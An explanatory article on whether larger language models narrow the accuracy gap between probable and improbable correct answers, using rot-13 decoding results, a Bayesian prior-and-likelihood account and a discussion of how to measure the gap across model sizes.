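# How model scale changes the accuracy gap between likely and unlikely correct answers

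## What it means for a correct answer to be likely or unlikely

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Such models, including OpenAI's GPT series, also take on tasks that seem to have little to do with prediction, such as decoding a cipher or counting the items in a list, where only one answer is right. Since 2023, researchers have found that models do these tasks more accurately when the right answer is an ordinary piece of text than when it is a strange one. This difference is the accuracy gap. It is much less settled whether the gap shrinks as developers build larger models.

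Rot-13, a cipher used on internet forums to hide spoilers, replaces each letter with the one thirteen places later in the alphabet, starting again at A after Z. It turns "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" into "Ner gurl abj ohvyqvat n oevqtr bs gurve bja?" Changing "own" to "owl" changes only the last letter of the coded sentence, from "bja" to "bjy". Decoding Y as L is no harder than decoding A as N. But in *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) gave the coded "owl" sentence to GPT-4, then one of the strongest models available, and it answered with "own".

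That answer is wrong because the instruction was to decode, and the letters spell "owl". It could be defended, since "owl" looks like a typo, fixing typos is often useful, and McCoy and colleagues suspect that people would make the same substitution. But the pattern isn't limited to one odd word. In a broader test on rot-13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of ordinary sentences correctly and 13% of scrambled ones.

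### How a text gets a probability

Developers train a language model through next-token prediction on a huge collection of text, mostly from the internet. Tokens are often whole words and sometimes pieces of words. At each position in the text, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), the journal version of the same study, gives the example "I wrote a", after which "letter" and "book" should get high probabilities and "waffle" a low one. The training procedure then compares the prediction with the token that really came next, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to give that token a higher probability another time. To write an answer, the finished model picks a token from its own predictions, adds it to the text and repeats.

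The same predictions can score a text that somebody else wrote. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one given everything before it:

P(w₁ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × P(w₃ | w₁w₂) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) calculate the probability of "I want English food" with a model far simpler than GPT-4. It predicts each word from only the previous one, using probabilities estimated from about 9,000 questions that people put to a restaurant guide. The probability is 0.25 that a question begins with "I", 0.33 that "want" follows "I", 0.0011 that "English" follows "want", 0.5 that "food" follows "English", and 0.68 that the question ends after "food". Multiplying these gives the sentence a probability of 0.000031, or about 1 in 32,000. The result is so low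 mostly because "English" rarely follows "want". Similarly, one surprising token at the end makes the owl sentence unlikely.

Each extra token multiplies a text's probability by a number no greater than one, so the probability of a long text soon becomes too small for a computer to store accurately. Researchers therefore use log probabilities. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the restaurant question scores −1.39 − 1.11 − 6.81 − 0.69 − 0.39 = −10.39 in natural logarithms. A text with a score closer to zero is more likely, and a text that scores 2.3 lower than another is about ten times less likely.

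### Output probability in a deterministic task

In a deterministic task, such as decoding rot-13, the input and the rule fix exactly one correct answer. A competent solver doesn't need to know how common that answer is. Finishing the sentence "I wrote a" is not deterministic, because many continuations would work, so it makes sense for a model to favor common ones.

Output probability is how likely the correct answer is as a piece of text, regardless of the question. "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?" has a low output probability because it is a very unlikely English sentence, even though the coded message and the rule determine it with certainty. To explain why output probability should affect a model that has been given the message, we need to consider how imperfect knowledge of the rule combines with expectations about text.

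Measuring how likely an answer is requires a model that scores the answer on its own. McCoy and colleagues used GPT-2, a much older OpenAI model, to score three sets of 100 sentences each. Using a separate scorer keeps the measure the same when the model under test changes. But its scores only approximate how likely the tested model would find each sentence, since a larger model trained on more text may rank some sentences differently.

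| Set | How the researchers made it | Example | Mean log probability of the answer | Mean log probability of the coded message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | News sentences in which no word was very surprising | Are they now building a bridge of their own? | −58.4 | −302.6 |
| Medium | Some words replaced by improbable ones of the same length | Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own? | −86.3 | −304.5 |
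| Low | The medium sentences with all but the first and last words shuffled | Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own? | −144.5 | −306.9 |

The sentences in every set average 98.7 characters and 19.7 tokens, so length cannot explain a difference in accuracy. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, the typical token had a probability of roughly 1 in 19 in a high-probability sentence and roughly 1 in 1,500 in a low-probability one. Over a whole sentence, this makes the high-probability one more than 10³⁷ times as likely.

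The low set is an extreme case because its sentences are ungrammatical as well as unlikely, and few people will ever need to decode a message like that. The medium set is closer to something a user might send, because the researchers checked that its sentences were grammatical. So a gap between the high and medium sets is arguably more worrying, even though it is smaller.

When the task is to count the items in a list, the answer is a number rather than a sentence, and researchers estimate its output probability from how often that number appears in a large body of text.

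### Input probability and task probability

Output probability is easy to confuse with two other quantities, and a badly designed test can mix all three.

Input probability is how likely the text given to the model is. In rot-13 decoding, the input is gibberish whatever the answer, so the last column of the table barely changes. In encoding, the English sentence is the input and the gibberish is the answer. GPT-4 scored 21% on high-probability inputs and 11% on low-probability ones when encoding, a smaller difference than in decoding.

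McCoy and colleagues found that input probability had little or no effect in most of the tasks they tried. The exception was a task that asked for the birthday of a public figure. They used four sets of 100 names, ranging from names that appeared at least 2,000 times in a sample of about 3.6 billion words to names that appeared between 5 and 19 times. They matched the birth dates across the sets, so the answers were the same and only the fame of the people differed. All five models in the journal version did markedly worse on the obscure names. That makes sense, because no rule leads from a name to a birth date, so a model must have learned the date in training.

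Task probability is how often a task appears in training text. Worked examples of multiplying a number by 9/5 and adding 32 are common online because this converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. Multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31 is about equally hard but has no such use. In 2023, GPT-4 got 33% of the Celsius-to-Fahrenheit problems right and none of the others.

Sorting gives a cleaner comparison because number sorting serves as a control. The researchers estimate that web text mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, and GPT-4 scored 80% on alphabetical sorting but 32% on reverse alphabetical sorting. Mentions of ascending and descending order are within a factor of about 1.5 of each other, and GPT-4 scored 82% on sorting numbers in ascending order and 80% in descending order. If GPT-4 had a general difficulty with sorting backwards, its score would have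 dropped for numbers too.

A fair measurement of the accuracy gap varies the likelihood of the answer while holding the task fixed and keeping the inputs comparable. Comparing ordinary sentences in rot-13 with odd sentences in rot-12 would be useless, because rot-13 is over 100 times more common in web text and the familiarity of the cipher would outweigh the effect of the answer's likelihood. In some tasks, the likelihood of the answer can be only partly separated from that of the input. When the model must swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it, the input and output share nearly all their words, so an unlikely answer nearly always comes with an unlikely input. McCoy and colleagues needed extra experiments before they could attribute the accuracy gap on this task mainly to the output.

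### What grows when a model grows

Scale is the size of a model and of its training. Researchers measure it in parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), training tokens (the amount of text the model learns from), and training compute (the number of arithmetic operations the training takes), which rises with the other two. The curves in Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 paper on scaling laws, reproduced by the podcast CoRecursive, show prediction error falling smoothly as each measure increases.

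An ideal test of scale would compare several models that differ only in size. Much of the early evidence on the accuracy gap instead compares GPT-3.5 with GPT-4. McCoy and colleagues describe GPT-3.5 as similar to GPT-4 but smaller, and chose it partly for that reason. The pair also has a practical advantage, because both models split text into tokens the same way and can therefore be tested on the same matched sentences.

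However, it is hard for an outsider to check that a model is "similar but smaller." Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, point out that the training data and internal weights of many leading systems are unavailable outside the companies that built them. If GPT-4 learned from more text about ciphers, or from better text in general, its scores would rise for reasons unrelated to its number of parameters. Companies also train their models further after next-token prediction to make them follow instructions, and that stage can change between releases. Even models with the same name can behave differently. In 2023 McCoy and colleagues noticed, without testing it systematically, that GPT-4 reversed lists of words much better through its chat website than through the programming interface they used for their experiments.

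OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, from November 2026, has since given a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Log-perplexity is the average log probability per token with the minus sign removed, so lower is better. In natural logarithms, those values mean that the typical probability assigned to the true next token rose from about 37% to about 40%. The test text was the company's own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, so the figures provide little direct evidence about English sentences. They do confirm that GPT-4 was the better predictor, but they don't show how much of the improvement came from size, data or method.

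Treating a version number as a measure of size is even riskier with later models. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (2025) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that GPT-5 used less compute than the model before it in pretraining, the long phase of next-token prediction. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi reads OpenAI's figures as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. On that reading, most of the improvement came from later training and from teaching models to reason before they answer. If GPT-5.2 turned out to have a smaller accuracy gap than GPT-4, scale would be a poor first guess at the reason.

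### Three things that could happen to the gap

As models grow, the accuracy gap could narrow, persist or widen. Overall accuracy can go up in all three cases, which is why a rising test score does not settle the matter. Suppose a small model decodes 40% of likely sentences and 20% of unlikely ones, a gap of 20 percentage points and an average of 30%. Here are three larger models it might grow into, with invented numbers:

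| Outcome | Likely answers | Unlikely answers | Gap | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrows | 62% | 58% | 4 points | 60% |
| Persists | 70% | 50% | 20 points | 60% |
| Widens | 80% | 40% | 40 points | 60% |

All three larger models have twice the small model's average, and they also do better than it on unlikely answers. Their values in the last column are the same.

An ordinary benchmark could give a higher score to the model that is less reliable on unusual text. If its makers collect sentences from real text, nearly all the answers will be likely ones, because unlikely sentences are by definition rare. If 95% of the items have likely answers, the model with the 4-point gap would score about 62%, and the model with the 40-point gap would score 78%.

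McCoy and colleagues report that GPT-4 did substantially better than GPT-3.5 on almost all their tasks, but that its accuracy still depended on the probability of the answer. In this comparison, greater scale did not eliminate the accuracy gap between likely and unlikely answers, but it may have narrowed the gap, widened it or left it unchanged. Determining which requires separate scores for likely and unlikely answers on each task.

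## Why greater scale could shrink, preserve or widen the gap

To predict how the gap will change in a larger model, we need to know what might cause it. McCoy and colleagues offer the best-developed explanation, which uses Bayes' rule. In their account, the gap depends on two quantities that probably both grow with scale but have opposite effects on it.

### Prior and likelihood

A model decoding a message should choose the output that is most probable given the input, written P(output | input). Bayes' rule splits this into parts:

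P(output | input) = P(input | output) × P(output) / P(input)

The coded message is the same for every candidate answer, so dividing by P(input) doesn't change which answer is most probable. The output that maximizes P(output | input) therefore also maximizes P(input | output) × P(output).

P(output) is the prior, which is how probable the answer is before the message is seen, and it corresponds to output probability. P(input | output) is the likelihood, which measures how well the message fits a proposed answer. In rot-13, every sentence has exactly one coded form, so a perfect likelihood is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for every other. Multiplying by the prior leaves every wrong answer at zero, so the correct answer scores highest however low its prior is.

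McCoy and colleagues argue that a real model's likelihood is never quite this good. If several answers have a likelihood above zero, the prior affects which one the model chooses, so output probability influences a task where it should be irrelevant. In the extreme case, the model can't interpret the message at all, every answer fits about equally well, and the choice depends only on the prior. They think this is why GPT-4 once "decoded" a message in an unfamiliar cipher as "To be or not to be, that is the question." They also expect the effect in any system that models the distribution of text, so replacing next-token prediction with something else might not remove it.

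In a footnote, McCoy and colleagues say they do not claim that a language model computes a prior and a likelihood. They describe the problem a model is trained to solve, and predict that a system shaped by that problem will behave as if it combined the two. Ku and colleagues add that a Bayesian model can be useful even when a system only roughly approximates Bayesian inference. That seems reasonable, but it makes the account easy to fit to either result. Researchers could explain a smaller gap by saying the likelihood improved, or a larger one by saying the prior became stronger. To test the account, they need some evidence about both the prior and the likelihood that doesn't come from the gap itself.

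### One letter between "come" and "code"

With two candidate answers, logarithms turn the multiplication into a sum. Suppose the correct word is "code" and the tempting alternative is "come":

log [P(code | input) / P(come | input)] = log [P(code) / P(come)] + log [P(input | code) / P(input | come)]

The first term on the right is the log prior odds and the second is the log likelihood ratio. If their sum is positive, the model gives "code" the higher probability.

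As a made-up example, suppose "come" is 1,000 times more likely than "code" in this sentence, judging by the English alone. In rot-13 the two words become "pbzr" and "pbqr", which differ only in the third letter. Suppose also that the model decodes a letter wrongly with probability e, and that its errors are spread evenly over the other 25 letters. If it decodes the third letter as D, that result has probability 1 − e if the word is "code" and e/25 if the word is "come". The likelihood ratio in favor of "code" is therefore (1 − e) / (e/25).

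If the model misreads one letter in twenty (e = 0.05), the ratio is 475. This is strong evidence for "code", but the prior odds favor "come" by 1,000 to 1. In natural logarithms the sum is −6.9 + 6.2 = −0.7, so the model answers "come". If a larger model misreads one letter in a hundred, the ratio rises to 2,475, the sum becomes −6.9 + 7.8 = 0.9, and the model correctly answers "code". But the larger model may also have a stronger prior about English. If its prior odds favor "come" by 5,000 to 1, the sum falls back to −0.7 and the model answers "come" again.

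| Model | Misread letters | Prior odds for "come" | Likelihood ratio for "code" | Probability given to "code" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 5% | 1,000 | 475 | 32% |
| Larger, same prior | 1% | 1,000 | 2,475 | 71% |
| Larger, prior 5 times sharper | 1% | 5,000 | 2,475 | 33% |
| Larger, prior 20 times sharper | 1% | 20,000 | 2,475 | 11% |

When the correct word is "come" and the model reads an M, the prior and the likelihood both favor the right answer, so every model in the table gives it a probability of almost 100%. If the models picked answers in proportion to these probabilities, the accuracy gap on this pair of words would be 68 percentage points for the small model, and 29, 67 or 89 for the larger ones. The gap therefore narrows if the likelihood improves faster than the prior sharpens, stays about the same if both happen at the same rate, and widens if the prior sharpens faster.

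A model that always picks its most probable answer, as the models did in McCoy and colleagues' experiments, would instead switch between always wrong and always right on this word. The gap across a whole test then depends on how many items have prior odds strong enough to outweigh the likelihood.

A likelier wrong answer has the best chance of beating the correct one when the two differ by few letters. If two letters separated the candidates and the model read both correctly, a 5% error rate would give a likelihood ratio of 475 × 475, or about 226,000, and "come" would lose easily. This fits GPT-4's swap of "owl" for "own", which differ by one letter. The formula should therefore use how much likelier the best competing answer to the same coded message is than the correct one. The enormous difference in probability between McCoy and colleagues' ordinary and scrambled sentences is the wrong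 number to use, because those sentences answer different messages.

The example is cruder than a real model, which processes tokens that often span several letters and may misread a whole word at once, but it shows why training would encourage a model to rely on the prior. At a 1% error rate per letter, a model has only a 45% chance of reading all 80 letters of a sentence correctly. A model that knows English can correct most of these errors if the sentence is ordinary, but the same kind of correction introduces errors into an unusual sentence. Unusual sentences are rare in ordinary text, so relying on the prior reduces errors overall.

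Better reading also doesn't weaken the prior's effect on the log odds. For the matched pair above, the log odds of a right answer are the log likelihood ratio plus the prior term when the answer is "come", and the same ratio minus the prior term when it is "code". The difference is twice the prior term, however good the reading gets. Better reading closes the gap in percentage points only by pushing both accuracies toward 100%. The gap could reopen if the same model has to decode a harder cipher.

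### How fast the likelihood can improve

Ciphers make up a small part of a model's training data, so a larger model will read them better only if size helps with rare material. There is now good evidence that it does. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, trained language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on text mixed with invented tasks. They varied task frequency from roughly 1,000 examples per batch to one example every ten batches. Larger models learned tasks that were too rare for smaller ones to learn.

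One explanation is that tasks compete for the same parameters. When a small model trains on an example of a rare task, its parameters shift slightly toward solving that task, but many batches of ordinary text overwrite the change before the next example arrives. A larger model has already fitted the common material well, so that material causes weaker updates and the change persists. In a simplified mathematical version, a network of width N keeps the N features with the highest utility, defined as the frequency of the task times the importance of the feature to it. A wider network therefore also keeps the features with the next-highest utility.

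To check that forgetting mattered, Huang and colleagues kept the total number of examples fixed but presented them in bursts. Models learned less when the bursts were further apart. The researchers also point out that adding examples of a task may be a cheaper way to teach it than building a larger model.

Results for isolated facts are similar. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) describes models trained on web text mixed with biographies of 10,000 invented people. The biography frequency needed for 80% accuracy fell as a power law in model size, with an exponent of about 1.15. At that rate, a model ten times larger can learn biographies that appear one fourteenth as often. According to *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (2025), a model of fixed capacity will not learn a fact whose frequency is below some threshold, even if the fact appears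 many times in training.

This suggests that the likelihood should improve with model size, perhaps suddenly once a task clears the threshold. But progress could be slower because language has a very long tail of rare words. Under Zipf's law, a word's frequency is roughly proportional to 1/rank^α, where the most common word has rank 1 and α is close to 1. Each rare word hardly ever appears, but there are so many that together they make up a substantial share of text.

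*Effective Frontiers* (Zou, Gong and colleagues, 2026) assumes that knowledge consists of separate patterns with Zipf-distributed frequencies, and that models learn the common ones first. When the amount of data D is the bottleneck, the number of patterns learned grows as D^(1/α), where α is the Zipf exponent, and the share of text involving unlearned patterns shrinks as D^(−(α−1)/α). With α = 1.5, ten times as much data reduces the unlearned share by 54%. With α = 1.1, it reduces that share by only 19%, even though the model learns about eight times as many patterns, and the reduction approaches zero as α approaches 1.

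Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, derive the same exponent by a different argument and compare it with real models. They study why generated text tends to go wrong as it gets longer. In their simplified setting, a model trains on m tokens, and its output goes wrong whenever it generates a token that it saw only once in training. The chance of this at each step shrinks as m^(1/α−1). A larger training set covers more of the tail, but it also includes new rare tokens that appear only once.

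They then tested four model families, with sizes from 0.5 billion to about 70 billion parameters. They compared each model's uncertainty while generating text with its average prediction error on text written by people. The two should match, and a growing mismatch is a sign of accumulating errors. On two collections of English text, where α was close to 1, the mismatch shrank with model size as a power law with an exponent of about −0.05, so a tenfold increase in size removed roughly 11% of it. On programming solutions, where α was 1.5, the exponent was about −0.3, and the same increase removed about half.

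This evidence about the accuracy gap is indirect, because Cao and colleagues measured the stability of long passages and none of their tasks had a single right answer. The models also differed in more than size. The two newer families improved faster with size than the two older ones. The researchers suspect that changes in training data are the reason, although training details are public for only one of the four families.

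The heavy tail matters most if a model has to learn each kind of unusual text separately. Scale could then close the gap on a fixed set of test sentences, as the model learns the patterns they contain, but leave a gap on stranger sentences outside the test. If a model has learned how the letters shift, however, it can apply the rule to a sentence that has never existed before, and the heavy tail is much less of an obstacle.

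### Whether the prior sharpens

A model that predicts ordinary text better has, in one sense, a sharper prior almost by definition. The probabilities of all possible texts sum to one, so the model can make ordinary sentences more likely only by making other texts less likely. OpenAI's figures show that log-perplexity fell by 0.08 per token from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which makes the true text about five times as likely over 20 tokens. In the "come" and "code" example, a fivefold increase in the prior odds was enough to bring back the error. But OpenAI measured the drop on computer code, and the extra probability could have come from nonsense, in which case the odds between two grammatical sentences might not have changed at all.

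Studies of rare words suggest that larger models are less biased toward common ones. In *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size*, Oh, Yue and Schuler (2024) measured how well four families of models predicted the words in stories, newspaper editorials and other texts. Larger models predicted better in general, and their advantage was greatest for the rarest fifth of words. Removing the earlier part of the text worsened the larger models' predictions of these rare words more than the smaller models', which suggests that the larger models had been making better use of distant context.

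*The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty* (Momen and Zarrieß, 2026) found the same tendency in Pythia, a family of models that differ in size but trained on the same text in the same order. This makes Pythia a much cleaner test of scale than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Across about 15,000 words used metaphorically, the correlation between a word's rarity and its surprisal, a measure of how improbable the word was under the model, declined as the models got larger, within a range from 0.61 to 0.40.

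Word frequency is the simplest prior a model could have. A slightly more complex one predicts each word from the few before it, as in the restaurant-guide model that expects "want" after "I". Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, compared such short-sequence statistics with the predictions of more than 1,400 versions of language models saved at different points in training. Early in training, the predictions resembled word frequencies, then the statistics of two-word sequences, then three-word sequences, and so on up to five. The larger models moved further from the statistics of the shortest sequences. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that small models may have to rely on these statistics because they lack the capacity to learn more complex relations between words.

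Researchers can also look for the prior inside a model. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) measures how strongly word frequency enters each prediction, with 1 for full strength and 0 for no contribution. In Llama models reading Wikipedia passages, the value started high, fell quickly as context built up, and then leveled off. Larger models within a family generally leveled off at lower values.

These results would strongly suggest that the gap should narrow if the prior in the Bayesian account were only word frequency, but the answer to a cipher is usually a whole sentence. "Own" is more likely than "owl" mostly because it follows "building a bridge of their", and a model that has learned longer sequences will expect "own" there more strongly. Michaelov and colleagues found that predictions shifted from short sequences toward longer ones. So the prior on single words may be weakening while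 the prior on familiar sentences gets sharper. The Wikipedia result also comes from coherent text, where the context helps the model predict words. *The Direction of Ignorance* links reliance on word frequency to how informative the context is, and a coded message provides little context to a model that decodes it poorly.

A larger model may also adjust faster when text doesn't follow the usual patterns. Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, tested Pythia models on meaningless text generated using only the frequencies of single tokens or of token pairs. The models became good at predicting this text early in training, then got somewhat worse as they learned more sophisticated patterns. Later they improved again, apparently by using the earlier part of a passage to identify what sort of text it was. Toward the end of training,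 smaller models seemed to lose part of this ability, whereas larger ones kept it.

This complicates the idea of a single prior that gets harder to override as models grow. A large model could have strong expectations about ordinary English and still drop them after a few strange words. If so, scale should help more with thoroughly scrambled sentences than with the owl sentence, where nothing looks wrong until the last word.

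Some of the best evidence that a model's prior can override the context comes from experiments in which the context contradicts a fact the model has stored. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) reports that, across 31 models, larger ones were more likely to answer from memory in such cases. For questions about a country's official language, the correlation with size was 0.43. Part of the overall trend arose because some small models followed the context only on facts they had never learned. But models with at least 1.4 billion parameters knew most of the official languages, so memory and context did compete on those questions.

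*CUB* (2025), a benchmark of how well models use context, reports a similar result. Larger models generally did worse on one set of short contexts, many of which contradicted well-known facts. The paper proposes that a brief statement isn't enough to override a large model's deeply ingrained knowledge. But changing the prompt brought the models close to perfect scores on the contradictory contexts. The larger models evidently could follow the context, so at least some of the failure was about which source to trust. A cipher task leaves less room for that doubt because the instruction is to decode.

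Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, found that in the same models, greater scale strengthened the influence of stored knowledge in one setting and of the immediate text in another. They measured how much a word's appearance in the context raised the chance that the model would produce it. In two model families of up to about 13 billion parameters, the largest models were four times as resistant to false claims as the smallest, but twice as prone to copying arbitrary tokens. More copying might even help with unlikely answers when the task is to rearrange given words.

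Training after the next-token stage can sharpen a model's output further. Cao and colleagues found that instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, made models less uncertain as they generated text. The largest models became more certain than their accuracy on human text justified. The experiment doesn't show whether the extra certainty favors "come" over "code", but it suggests that a finished chatbot's prior may differ from that of the model it was trained from.

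### Learning the exact rule

If a model never misreads letters, e is zero, the likelihood ratio is infinite and no prior can change the answer. McCoy and colleagues doubt that neural networks reach this point, because they rarely assign probabilities of exactly zero or one. But a model that always picks its most probable answer doesn't have to be perfect. If the alternative is R times as likely under the prior and differs by one letter, the model gets the word right as long as e is below 25/(R + 25). That threshold is 2.4% for odds of 1,000 to 1, 0.5% for 5,000 to 1, and 0.0025% for a million to one. The gap could therefore close quite abruptly as a model went from a rough grasp of the cipher to a nearly exact one, even if its prior also became much sharper.

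One of Huang and colleagues' invented tasks, modular addition, shows how this could happen. In modular addition, numbers wrap around after reaching a maximum, like hours on a clock. Rot-13 is the same kind of arithmetic on the 26 letters of the alphabet. The researchers used 100 arbitrary tokens as the numbers, trained the models on half of the 10,000 possible pairs, and tested them on the other half. Only the larger models whose training included the task often enough learned to solve the test pairs. These models had developed internal features with a wave-like structure that suits circular arithmetic, so they had learned more than a list of answers.

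The largest of these models had 4 billion parameters. Because the tokens were arbitrary, the experiment couldn't show whether likely answers had an advantage. Its result also required both larger models and frequent practice, so size alone may not produce an exact rule for a cipher that hardly anybody uses.

A model can apply an exact rule more easily by writing and running a program. McCoy and colleagues noticed in informal trials that a version of GPT-4 with this ability did much better on their tasks. A correct decoding program shifts every letter by the same amount, however likely or unlikely the resulting text is. The model's prior can still affect how it writes the program or reports the result, but not the decoding itself.

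A model that has learned the exact rule should also make different mistakes from one that only approximates it better than before. A model that reads better but still imperfectly will keep replacing odd words with common ones. If a model has learned the rule exactly, its remaining errors should come from elsewhere, such as losing its place in a long message, and should be about as frequent in ordinary sentences as in strange ones.

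## How to compare the gap across models of different sizes

The accuracy gap can shrink even if a model depends on output probability just as much. A very weak model gets almost everything wrong and a very strong one gets almost everything right, so neither can have a large gap. Researchers call these floor and ceiling effects.

The three invented models below differ in ability but are equally sensitive to output probability. Log-odds, the natural logarithm of accuracy divided by error rate, are a convenient scale for measuring that sensitivity. An accuracy of 50% has log-odds of 0, 73% has log-odds of 1, 88% of 2 and 95% of 3, so equal steps in log-odds cover fewer percentage points as accuracy approaches 100%. Each model's log-odds are exactly 2 units higher for likely answers than for unlikely ones.

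| | Weak model | Middling model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on likely answers | 4.7% | 73% | 99.3% |
| Accuracy on unlikely answers | 0.7% | 27% | 95.3% |
| Gap in percentage points | 4 | 46 | 4 |
| Ratio of accuracies (likely ÷ unlikely) | 7.1 | 2.7 | 1.04 |
| Ratio of errors (unlikely ÷ likely) | 1.04 | 2.7 | 7.1 |
| Log-odds difference | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The gap would widen enormously between the weak and middling models and nearly close between the middling and strong ones, so the reported effect of scale would depend on which models were tested. The example is plausible because GPT-4's scores of 51% and 13% on rot-13 differ by 1.94 log-odds units.

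The same problem has misled psychologists. In the attentional blink, people often miss a target that appears shortly after another one, and experiments disagreed about whether a harder first target makes the blink worse. *T1 difficulty does not modulate the magnitude of the attentional blink* points out that the accuracy curves converged near 100% in every experiment that found such an effect, while they stayed roughly parallel in the others.

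### What each measure assumes

When the gap is measured in percentage points, a point counts the same at every level of accuracy. This is reasonable for estimating how many extra messages a model will get wrong, and for that purpose the strong model's 4-point gap matters less than the middling model's 46-point gap. But it is a poor guide to whether the model has become less sensitive to how likely the correct answer is.

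For the same models, sensitivity almost disappears as ability rises if measured by the ratio of accuracies, but grows sevenfold if measured by the ratio of errors. The ratio of accuracies is very unstable when accuracy is near zero, since getting two unlikely answers right instead of one cuts it in half. The ratio of errors is similarly unstable when accuracy is near 100%, but it can still matter there if failures have serious consequences, because the strong model fails on about 1 in 150 likely answers and 1 in 21 unlikely ones.

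Comparing gaps in log-odds assumes that output probability shifts every item's log-odds by the same amount. The Bayesian example with "come" and "code" partly supports this, because the prior added or subtracted a fixed amount however well the model decoded the cipher, but that example had only one word and two possible answers. Suppose half the items in a test are as hard as they were for the weak model above, and the other half are as easy as they were for the strong one. Overall accuracy is then 52% for likely answers and 48% for unlikely ones, a log-odds difference of only 0.16, although the difference within each half is 2. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends accounting for item difficulty before claiming that an ability has appeared suddenly, and the same advice applies to the accuracy gap.

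With several models, a logistic regression can estimate how the gap changes with size:

log-odds of a correct answer = a + b × log(size) + c × likely + d × log(size) × likely

"Likely" is 1 for items with likely answers and 0 for the rest. The coefficient d is the interaction between size and probability. On the log-odds scale, the gap narrows as model size increases if d is negative, stays the same if d is zero, and widens if d is positive.

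*Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) used this kind of regression to study a different gap, between easier and harder ways of testing the same ability. McCoy and colleagues instead ran a separate regression for each model. On rot-13, output probability had a significant effect for both GPT-3.5 (p < 10⁻⁴) and GPT-4 (p < 10⁻⁷). The smaller p-value doesn't show that GPT-4 is more sensitive, because a p-value also depends on how close a model's accuracy is to the floor. Testing whether the effects differ requires putting both models in the same regression.

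Whether the gap widens with model size can depend on how accuracy is measured. *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times* explains that if the lines on an interaction graph don't cross, some stretching of the measurement scale will remove the interaction. If they cross, no stretching that keeps the scores in order can remove it. So if a larger model does better on likely answers and worse on unlikely ones, the gap has widened by any measure that keeps the scores in order. If it does better on both, as GPT-4 generally did, different measures may give different answers.

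Comparing models that have the same accuracy on likely answers avoids this problem. Of two such models, the one that does better on unlikely answers has the smaller gap by every measure in the table. Researchers could try to match the accuracies by giving the stronger model a harder version of the task, such as a rarer cipher, but the two models would then be doing different tasks.

### Partial credit

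McCoy and colleagues gave a decoded sentence no credit if even one letter was wrong. Edit distance is more lenient. It counts the single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the model's answer into the correct one, so it can show differences between two conditions even when almost every answer in both is wrong.

When GPT-3.5 encoded sentences into rot-13, it got 2% of the ordinary sentences and 5% of the scrambled ones exactly right. But its answers were closer to the correct text for ordinary sentences, at an average of 24.2 edits away, compared with 38.5 for scrambled ones. This test varied the probability of the input rather than the answer, but it shows that when accuracy is near zero, a difference of three correct answers can make the gap appear to run in the wrong direction.

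Edit distance is misleading in other ways too. Writing "own" instead of "owl" counts as one edit, the same as a meaningless typo, although it is exactly the kind of error that output probability explains. A fluent answer unrelated to the message counts as dozens. GPT-4's answers averaged 3.4 edits from the correct text in rot-13 and 68.4 in rot-10, where it sometimes produced famous quotations. For sentences with one planted odd word, McCoy and colleagues also checked that word on its own, regardless of other errors in the sentence. That seems a better way to give partial credit for this question.

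### When smooth progress looks like a jump

Exact-match scoring can also make gradual improvement look sudden. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer et al., 2023) argues that this explains many reported "emergent abilities", which seem to appear abruptly once models reach a certain size. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and errors are independent, it gets all n tokens of an answer right with probability pⁿ. For a 20-token answer, raising p from 90% to 99% raises exact-match accuracy from 12% to 82%, while the expected number of wrong tokens falls from 2 to 0.2.

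Schaeffer and colleagues tested this by having four models from the GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. Accuracy on answers of four or five digits seemed to rise abruptly with size, but the same answers improved smoothly when the researchers scored them by token edit distance. The small models seemed unable to do the arithmetic partly because the test had too few questions. With more questions, every model scored above chance.

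This affects the accuracy gap too, and switching to log-odds doesn't solve the problem. Suppose that models of every size make twice as many token errors on unlikely sentences as on likely ones, and that each sentence has 20 tokens:

| Token errors, likely and unlikely | Exact match, likely and unlikely | Gap | Log-odds difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 40% | 1.2% and 0.004% | 1 point | 5.8 |
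| 5% and 10% | 36% and 12% | 24 points | 1.4 |
| 0.5% and 1% | 90% and 82% | 9 points | 0.7 |

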